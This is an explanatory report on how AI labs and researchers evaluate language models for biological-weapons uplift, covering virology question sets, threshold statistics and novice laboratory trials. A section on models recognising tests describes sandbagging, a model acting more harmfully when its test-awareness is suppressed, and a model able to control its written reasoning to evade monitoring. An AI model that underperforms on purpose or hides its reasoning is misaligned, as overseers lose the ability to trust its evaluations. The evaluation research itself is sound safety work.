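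On present evidence, the most likely pattern is intermediate, with knowledge and skill growing fairly steadily but the chance of completing a chain able to climb fast once success at the hardest stage becomes more likely. Years of test scores support the steady growth. The case for a fast climb rests mostly on arithmetic and the example of cybersecurity, because biology has no full-chain test like the simulated network. Anterola and colleagues would treat a persistent rise in the estimates for the late, mostly physical stages as an important signal. They also note that none of the candidate tests they reviewed directly measures the delivery stage, so evaluators would have to infer any change there from expert opinion.

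## Testing the model alone, and what a score can rule out

The simplest way to look for dangerous ability is to give a model questions and mark its answers. This takes no volunteers or laboratory, and a developer can repeat it on every new model. Soon after the release of Claude Opus 4, the research organisation Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, which counted the biological tests in developers' latest system cards. Automatically marked question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

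### How the questions work

Marking is easy when a model picks its answer from a list. When it writes its own answer, human experts or another AI model have to apply a marking scheme, which introduces errors. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions schemes so rigid that they fail a correct answer for using different units, and AI markers that favour answers from models in their own family.

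The Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, is probably the most informative public test of this kind. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released it in April 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people who worked on the test, describes 322 questions developed with 57 expert virologists. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page on a public tracker of AI capabilities, a typical question presents an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Many questions came from practical problems the virologists had met in their own work, and the test's developers tried to avoid anything a web search would answer.

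Virologists also took the test, answering questions from their own sub-fields that they had not written or reviewed. They scored 22.1% on average, even with internet access.

The scoring rule partly explains why experts score so low on the VCT. In the format that SecureBio recommends, an answer counts only if it includes every correct option and no wrong one. Suppose an expert judges each of a question's five options correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is then 0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22. With 90% accuracy on each option, it would be 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. A fairly modest gap in judgement can therefore produce a large gap in VCT scores. The questions are also so specialised that, according to Epoch AI, they approach the limits of what experts agree on.

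The answer format can hide progress from one model to the next. OpenAI tested o3 on an easier version of the VCT, with one correct option per question, and its system card showed o3 scoring 59%, the same as the older o1, suggesting no improvement at this kind of work. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. OpenAI's early version also had a slightly different set of questions.

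GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts by the measure in the AI Frontiers commentary, and o3 reached the 95th percentile. Scores have risen since. The latest come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

| Who took the test | Year of release | VCT score | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | – | 22% | Epoch AI |
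| o1 | 2024 | 35% | Reed and colleagues |
| o3 | 2025 | 44% | Reed and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | About 41% | Anterola and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | About 38% | Anterola and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 48% | TakeoverBench |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | About 52% | Anterola and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | 59% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |

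The rise from 35% to nearly 60% is real, but small differences between scores mean little. On a test of 322 questions, a score of 58% has a margin of error of about five points either way. How a tester runs the questions matters at least as much, which may be why Claude Opus 4.5 has two scores ten points apart. Anthropic recently updated its version of the VCT to support newer models' reasoning settings. The update reversed the order of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had scored 59% and 56% under the old version. Anthropic doesn't regard the changes as meaningful.

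Another test, ProtocolQA from the research organisation FutureHouse, measures whether a model can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. The AI Frontiers commentary reports that o3 scored 78%, against 79% for human experts. OpenAI has a harder version without answer options, but Anterola and colleagues judge that models are approaching saturation on that version too. Epoch AI doubts the whole design because the artificial errors may not resemble real ones, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

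OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, the firm that Casagrande chaired, also wrote a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5 saturated the questions for all five stages they cover. OpenAI introduced TroubleshootingBench with GPT-5 to test tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and rarely write down. Anterola and colleagues count this test as unsaturated, though mainly because it is new. Only OpenAI uses it, so it can't yet be used to compare several companies' models on one scale, which the VCT does well.

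### Passing and failing

All of these tests are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. An attack needs every stage to succeed, so a model that is useless at a necessary stage can't help a novice past it. If a model can't pick out the fault in an experiment from a list of options, it is unlikely to guide somebody through real laboratory work, where there is no list. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the model or its user may still fail at a stage the test left out.

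McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of how a developer might do this. Before running a troubleshooting test, the developer registers a cutoff of 60%, the score of people with undergraduate science degrees. A score below the cutoff is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, but a score above it is only minor evidence that the model has this ability, and the developer has to do more testing.

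Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how unequal the two results can be. Suppose that an evaluator starts with a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 30% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.018,

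or just under 2%. If it passes, the chance rises to about 44%, which is a reason to investigate but still leaves the model more likely harmless than dangerous. The table adds two ways in which the test could get worse.

| State of the test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works well | 95% | 30% | 2% | 44% |
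| Saturated | 99% | 95% | 5% | 21% |
| Fails to draw out the model's ability | 70% | 30% | 10% | 37% |

In the saturated case, a fail would still be reassuring, but only about 4% of models would fail. A pass raises the evaluator's estimate of the probability of danger only from 20% to 21%. In practice, the test can no longer rule out danger, and it provides almost no evidence that danger is present. A test can saturate at scores well below 100% because tests contain mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues cite a finding that scores on several biology tests levelled off early, probably because some of the official answers were wrong.

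The VCT differs slightly because it lost its power to rule out danger before it became saturated. Anthropic's rule-out line was the expert average of about 22%, and a score above that line can't be used as evidence of safety, even if it is far below the maximum. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 called the test saturated because the model had beaten the experts. Epoch AI thought this was a mistake, because the best score at the time was 43.8% and it was implausible that faulty questions accounted for the rest. Epoch AI was right that the test could still separate one model from another, as later scores confirm.

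Raising the line wouldn't help. A low score is reassuring only if somebody who scored that low would be unable to do the work, and virologists who average 22% on this test do it for a living. With a line at 70%, a developer could declare a model safe for lacking an ability that human experts don't need. The AI Frontiers commentary makes a similar complaint, that companies are setting levels of concern so high that real virologists would count as harmless. (The comparison isn't perfect, because virologists also have practised hands, and a model has to make up for its user's lack of them.)

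Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.1 show that question-based tests can now rule out little at the lower threshold. The model scored more than two and a half times the expert average on the VCT. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks it carried out as an agent, where Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. Anthropic concludes only that the model "may cross the CB-1 threshold". The company plans to drop a third test, which asks for DNA designs, because the automatic marking can pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that might. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, notes that since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on the overall level of risk.

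### Why a score is a lower bound

Even a failing score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best. OpenAI's system card for o3, which Reed and colleagues quote, describes evaluations as "a lower bound for potential capabilities". The same model can score quite differently depending on its instructions, the software around it, the computing power it is allowed to use on each answer and the number of attempts. If it finds the right answer to a question 40% of the time, five independent attempts will include at least one right answer 92% of the time. The extra attempts help an expert who can recognise the right answer much more than they help a novice who can't.

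Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation most reduces the reliability of a fail, which is the result evaluators most want to trust. In the last row of the table above, it makes a dangerous model fail 30% of the time instead of 5%. A model that fails then has about a 10% chance of being dangerous, more than five times the chance with a good test.

Refusals also lower scores, sometimes by a lot, as SecureBio's comparison of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 showed. To avoid this, developers test a "helpful-only" version of the model, from which they have removed the training to refuse. Anthropic did so for several of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, using an earlier snapshot of the model. But an earlier snapshot may be less capable than the finished model, and McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards sometimes outscore those without, perhaps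 because the extra training used to remove safeguards damages other abilities. Anthropic's helpful-only version still refused or did poorly on a small fraction of tasks, though the company doubts that this affected its conclusions.

Tests can also underestimate a model if it has no access to tools. Many question sets measure only what a model can work out from the question alone, so a low score can't rule out that it would do better with a search engine or biological design tools.

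The lower bound also applies only to the skill the test measures. A model that has seen the questions in training, or that spots clues in the wording of the options, can score higher than it would from understanding alone. Test-makers can keep questions private to guard against the first problem, but then outsiders can't check them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. If it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, better instructions may not recover the lost performance. Anthropic has been studying test recognition across several models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has separate sections on detecting signs of this recognition inside the model and on suppressing those signs, and the *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* lists it among the subjects of the company's alignment assessment.

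The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are mildly worrying. Anthropic adjusted the model's internal activity to weaken its recognition of tests, then repeated its automated checks of the model's behaviour. According to the company's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while the effect on other tests was limited. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may help malicious users more in real life than in tests, or it may spot misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, which it would also do outside tests. Mowshowitz thought it shouldn't be very hard to find out which was true. He also noted that the adjustment reduced the model's stated recognition of tests much more than any unstated recognition.

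This experiment is mainly about willingness to help, and we can learn little from that about how well a model could answer a virology question. The September 2026 system card has some indirect evidence on sandbagging. Anthropic found none when it monitored internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Testers who look for sandbagging by reading a model's reasoning should therefore be less confident when they find nothing.

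This probably makes little difference to the lower threshold at present, because holding back can only lower a score, and the leading models already score above the lines that developers set for ruling the ability out. It matters much more for the upper threshold, where developers still argue that their models aren't good enough and use low scores as part of their evidence.

### Epoch AI's critique

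Epoch AI looked at eight developers and concluded that their tests didn't provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Its reasons included saturation and secrecy. Except for the published question sets, developers said so little about their methods that readers mostly had to take the results on trust. Fear of helping attackers could justify some of this secrecy, but it hardly justifies leaving out a test's scoring range. Anthropic left out the range for its Claude Opus 4 uplift trial, and the stated level of concern seemed to require a score of 125%.

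Coverage was also uneven. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini, while Epoch AI knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done any. A bad result means extra work and restrictions for the company that reports it, so developers have a reason to test too little. Epoch AI suggested that readers might put more trust in outside testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

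Epoch AI also objected that the tests leave out most of the physical work. Answering a question about a failed experiment takes no manual skill or equipment, which sceptics consider the main obstacles to an attack. Epoch AI thought the sceptics might be overstating the importance of manual skill, but agreed that answering them would probably take trials in real laboratories.

Despite all this, Epoch AI largely supported Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Supporting the decision is consistent with finding the tests weak, because Anthropic had claimed only that it couldn't rule the danger out, and weak tests are a good reason for that.

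The AI Frontiers commentary, published shortly before Claude Opus 4, draws a much more alarming conclusion from the same kind of evidence. It treats VCT scores as a reasonable proxy for useful ability, and argues that public models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude" because they offer the skills of a few hundred top virologists to hundreds of millions of people. But that estimate holds only if a high-scoring model gives practical skill to whoever uses it, which no question-based test can establish. The commentary's other argument, that developers need months to build safeguards and shouldn't wait for proof, doesn't depend on that assumption and is more convincing.

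### What developers leave out of their reports

In response to the complaint about secrecy, McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called STREAM in August 2025. It lists 28 things that a system card should explain about its chemical and biological question sets, including the number of questions, the model version, the elicitation methods and the results that would rule an ability in or out. Experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies commented on the drafts. A developer may withhold sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body that vouches for them publicly. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet every item while describing a bad test.

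Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the system cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria they assessed, eight were fully met by at least one card and another eight were partly met by at least one. None of the cards met the remaining seven.

Some of the gaps were easy to fix. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, so readers could see progress but not how good the model was. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The VCT comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the humans had taken the harder version. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an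 example, so readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall or reasoning. With so few questions, a score near 50% would also have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

The seven unmet criteria included full details of elicitation, which readers need to judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate elicitation. None of the three companies specified what combination of results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published levels of concern for individual tests, and OpenAI had internal ones, but neither explained how it would combine the results into an overall conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, but they want each developer to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would point to a higher level of risk. The developer could still change its interpretation as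 new information came in.

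## Trials that measure how much a model helps novices

Tests of the model alone leave out the person using it, who may ask for the wrong thing, believe a bad answer, or get a good answer and still ruin the experiment. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to give people a task and compare those who can use the model with those who can't.

### What random assignment adds

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which participants get the model, so talent and motivation should differ little between the two groups. Both groups attempt the same task, and in a careful trial the people marking the results don't know which group each result came from. If one group does clearly better, the model is the most likely cause.

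The result of a trial depends as much on the comparison group as on the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2023 classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientist students information with both peaceful and harmful uses. The exercise had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much the students would have found with a search engine.

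Researchers also have to choose how to express the uplift. Write p₀ for the success rate without the model and p₁ for the rate with it. Suppose that p₀ is 5% and p₁ is 17%. Then

- the difference, p₁ − p₀, is 12 percentage points
- the ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀, is 3.4
- the odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in the two groups, is (0.17 ÷ 0.83) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 3.9.

All three are correct, but different trials report different ones, so their headline numbers aren't directly comparable. The ratio also can't exceed 1 ÷ p₀, because p₁ can't exceed 100%, so it can't be large when the comparison group does well.

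### Plans on paper

The early trials asked people to write plans, which is safe and fairly cheap. In a study that RAND published in 2024, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from summer 2023. Gupta and colleagues report that experts found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time). OpenAI ran a similar study, also published in 2024, which included 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the students' accuracy by about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, too small a gain to distinguish from chance. Both results are out of date because the models are now several generations old.

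In Anthropic's spring 2025 planning trial for Claude Opus 4, participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored about 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set its level of concern at five times the comparison group's score. Epoch AI noticed that this would require an impossible score of 125%. The highest possible ratio was 4.

A fivefold threshold was not useful here because people without the model scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold improvement. The threshold would have made sense if they had scored 10%. The ratio of 2.53 therefore looks more reassuring than it should, since access to the model closed about half of the gap between the comparison group's score and a perfect score (38 of 75 percentage points). Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology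 Tasks* that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. They also criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants, which makes any ratio imprecise.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger planning trial and set a numerical decision rule. They invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. The biology part was open to people who had taken at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but hadn't finished a degree in one, which is close to how developers define a novice in their thresholds.

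The biology part had three groups. The first group, of 45 people, wrote a plan using only the internet, then revised it on a second day with an unreleased frontier model. The second group, also of 45, wrote a plan using only the internet. The third group, of 49, had the model from the start. Gupta and colleagues could therefore measure how much the model helped with writing a new plan separately from how much it helped with improving an old one. Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

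Uplift counted as "material" only if at least one measure of plan quality improved in both comparisons. Each improvement had to be at least 10% of the measure's range, which is one point on a scale from 0 to 10, or ten percentage points on an estimated probability. It also had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for the number of measures. The correction makes the test stricter because, among many measures, a few will look significant by luck. With 20 measures, each one would have to reach 0.25% instead of 5%.

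No biological measure met these criteria; only the radiological plans did. Biology also showed the least uplift of the four domains. Yet experts rated the model's instructions as good as an expert teacher's in 19% of the biology cases, so expert-level instruction was apparently not enough to produce materially better plans.

This is the clearest decision rule in any of these trials, and by far the best protected against false alarms, but it could miss an important change in a small probability. If experts gave plans written without the model a 3% chance of success and plans written with it a 9% chance, the model would have tripled the chance, but the six-point gain would still fall short of the required ten. One of the two expert panels gave biological plans written with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. By that panel's ratings, the gain on this measure couldn't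 have exceeded 2.6 points, even if the other plans had no chance of success.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the deeper limitation that nobody can carry out the plans. So the grades are experts' predictions of whether the plans would work, and those predictions may be wrong.

### Answering hard questions with a model's help

Zhang and colleagues gave novices questions with known answers instead of asking them for plans. The questions came in eight sets of biological tasks to do on a computer, including the VCT, and novices had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI could switch between several models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the trial, Claude Opus 4. The others could use the internet, but without AI-written search summaries.

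The overall effect was large. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an odds ratio, and on their adjusted figures accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, which is closer to 3.4 times. On the VCT, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while expert virologists averaged 22%. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three tests that had expert scores.

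Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25%, while a model on its own scored 49%. Some of the help the models could have given never reached the novices' final answers, even though the novices had plenty of time and no laboratory work to do. Novices with models were also overconfident, scoring about 45% when they said they were 100% confident.

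The advantage disappeared on one long virology task, where the group with models scored 53% and the group without scored 58%, a gap well within chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based, and they suspect that this removed the need to search for information, the step where the models would have helped most. If they are right, much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source, and a novice who already had it would gain less. The result is hard to interpret, though, because they also left out a necessary part of the instructions by mistake.

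These results come from fewer people than it seems. Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds did the coding and agent tasks, usually one task each. The other six sets, including the VCT, rest on ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science, who alternated between working with and without models over two months. Comparing people with themselves is efficient because it cancels out differences in ability, but the sample is still only ten people, however many questions they answer. Those ten also lacked the relevant technical background that OpenAI's definition of a novice requires, and some participants in the study had experience of testing language models.

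Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. The figure applies to safeguards in mid-2025, and some of the participants it includes may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

### Into the laboratory

Physical trials are slower and much rarer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small one at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory spent about three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. All ten had the internet, and five of them also had OpenAI's o1.

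Three of the five people in the o1 group finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After a second attempt, the totals were four in the o1 group and three in the internet group, and laboratory analysis confirmed the product for three and two of them, respectively. With groups this small, chance alone would give the o1 group a first-attempt lead of at least three to one 26% of the time. With one success in the internet group, all five people in the o1 group would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant.

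The staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike. Romero-Severson and colleagues treat the numbers as pilot results and argue that such studies should mainly describe how people use a model and where it fails to help. In an earlier version of the study, which used ChatGPT with voice and a camera, they observed that the model kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 version seemed to fix this, though users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

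*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative laboratory trial so far. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. The Frontier Model Forum, one of the funders, had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

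The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the model group. The model group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that screen for dangerous requests switched off. For the internet group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

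The participants had five tasks on harmless material: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

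Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The trial therefore provided no evidence that models helped novices complete the whole sequence, and the small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The difference was significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who attended nearly every session. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached each step except the final step of assembling DNA.

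### How much a null result can rule out

Hong and colleagues calculated that about 75 people per group would give their trial 90% *power*, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they expected. They assumed, based on simulations, that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core sequence. The actual rates were so much lower that the trial had far less power than planned.

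Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the model group would have needed at least 13 successes among its 77 members for its advantage to be statistically significant under the trial's test. That is a success rate of 17%, more than two and a half times the internet group's 6.6%. If models truly doubled the success rate to 13.2%, we would expect only about ten successes in the model group, which would not have been significant.

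Chance also affects the number of successes in the internet group. Taking both groups into account, a trial of this size would produce a significant result for a true doubling only about 29% of the time. Hong and colleagues calculate slightly higher power, probably because they use a different test. They give 36% for an odds ratio of 2, which here means a success rate of about 12%, and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. To detect a doubling from 6.6% with 90% power, a trial would need around 350 people per group.

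The trial still provides some evidence against a doubling, because the model group had a slightly lower success rate (four of 77) than the comparison group (five of 76). These counts are about 2.6 times as likely if models make no difference as if they double success, when each hypothesis is given the underlying success rate that fits the counts best. An evaluator who considered only these two hypotheses and gave a doubling a 30% chance before the trial would give it about 14% afterwards, which is a meaningful drop but far from ruling it out.

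Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate that access to AI models makes success 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model's assumptions hold. They estimate an 85.5% probability that AI models help at all. They chose this analysis after the trial had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

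The usual summary of the trial is the figure 1.42, which is easy to misuse because it applies to a single hypothetical task. Multiplying it across three tasks would give about 2.9, but the improvement estimated from the same statistical model is only 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The single-task upper limit of 2.62 is more useful for judging a threshold. It makes a fivefold improvement on a typical task very unlikely with mid-2025 models, at least for similar people under similar conditions.

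### Why the two kinds of result diverge

Most of these studies used models from roughly the same generation, so the contrast is hard to explain by progress in AI. The table omits the Amazon trial because that trial gives no single success rate.

| Trial | Task | Without a model | With a model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Written plan | 25% | About 63% | 2.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Questions and coding | About 5% | About 17% | 3.4 |
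| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Short laboratory task, two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Hong and colleagues | Core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed and says that limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill are significant barriers for non-experts. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. That makes sense if the hard part is seeing how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. It also means that the internet group had useful help without a model. The VCT is designed so that web searches are of little use, so people without a model were bound to do badly on it. Part of the gap between the two kinds of trial therefore comes from how much the internet helped the comparison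 group.

Tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. Cell culture depends heavily on careful handling and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. The bottleneck was somewhere in the other two core tasks, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 53 people in the model group who succeeded at cell culture, only four (8%) completed both of those tasks. In the internet group, it was five of 42 (12%). Even if everyone in the model group had succeeded at cell culture, a rate of 8% on the other two tasks would have produced only about six successes.

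Hong and colleagues found that the models gave bad advice on assembling DNA, often producing wrong sequences and recommending wrong materials. People with models asked for their first materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, saying that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

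*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the only thing stopping the novices.

A novice who follows one wrong recommendation in a laboratory may lose several days, whereas a wrong answer on the VCT loses only one mark. The novice may also not realise that the advice was to blame. An expert could often catch the mistake, but Hong and colleagues suspect that novices lack the background to do so, or to know what to ask next. The overconfidence that Zhang and colleagues measured would make this worse.

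The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have been the quickest way to get help. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture. The model group's confidence in the models fell between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

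All-or-nothing scoring widens the gap further. Zhang and colleagues averaged scores over many separate tasks, while the main result of the laboratory trial counts only people who completed everything. The model group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, which suggests the model gave some help that the final count doesn't show. That help is no use to an attacker who gives up after eight weeks, but one with more time might go on to finish.

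In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse. Drawing on the laboratory experience of SecureBio's scientists, they argue that "tacit knowledge" is a loose label for any practical know-how, and that some misuse would need only foundational skills. The cell culture results partly support them, because many beginners learned a supposedly difficult skill within weeks. The low completion rate for the core sequence is evidence against them. Even that rate may overstate how often novices would succeed in the real world, because Active Site supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified the DNA task and never required participants to combine the separate tasks into one project.

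### What mid-2025 models say about later ones

The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. Superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. The virologists knew the work best but seem to have underestimated how hard it is for a beginner.

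That is a good reason to distrust confident claims, based on test scores, about what novices could do with the models of 2025, but a much weaker reason to expect the same result from later models. The newest model in the trial was six months old by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. A post by one of the trial's researchers for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

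How well the result applies to newer models depends on what held the novices back. If it was poor manual skill, a better chatbot won't help much, and the result could stay true for years. If it was bad advice, each new model might weaken the result. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models' advice became more accurate from mid-2025 to 2026, and give an example in which an older model recommended the wrong materials and method while a newer one chose correctly. This is worrying because the errors were concentrated near the bottleneck. If better advice raised the share of people who finish the other two tasks after completing cell culture from 8% to 25%, with everything else unchanged, the model group's success rate would rise from 5.2% to about 17%. But we can't tell from the accuracy of advice alone how many novices would turn it into a working experiment.

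Novices are also likely to get better at using AI, and the tools built around the models are likely to improve. For this reason, Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. METR adds that outsiders can take months to build software that makes a model more useful, so a trial conducted soon after a model's release may underestimate what people will eventually do with it.

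After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only slow progress, predicting that 7% of a group using models would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. These predictions may be too low, since Parry and colleagues note that models have tended to outpace near-term forecasts on tests. If a repeat found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

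METR proposes a new laboratory trial about every six months, with cheaper tests of each model in between. It puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, comparable to that of some leading question sets. It considers skilled staff the scarcer resource, since a team of four worked on the trial for over a year. This schedule would keep the evidence closer to current models, but the trials would also have to be larger or use finer measures to detect small differences. A repeat with 76 people per group would almost certainly detect a jump to 25%. If the true rates were 6.6% without a model and 11% with one, as the forecasters expect for 2030, it would find a significant difference only about one time in six.

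## Judging how much a model helps experts

Most of the novices in the Active Site trial failed at work that trained biologists do routinely. The trial therefore has little bearing on Anthropic's upper threshold, which concerns whether a model can stand in for a world-leading specialist. That ability is hard to measure because people who can recognise world-leading work are nearly as scarce as people who can do it.

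Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, because Google DeepMind has published no upper threshold and Anterola and colleagues found no concrete test for OpenAI's. Anthropic has judged each of its Mythos models below CB-2, but it changed the definition of CB-2 after the first one. The third column of the table gives the key words of the definition that applied at the time.

| Model | Date in 2026 | What the model must be able to do | Anthropic's judgement |
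|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | "Significantly help" | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | "Functionally substitute" | Not crossed, but "near the border" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | "Functionally substitute" | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | "Functionally substitute" | Not crossed |

### Errors in expert protocols

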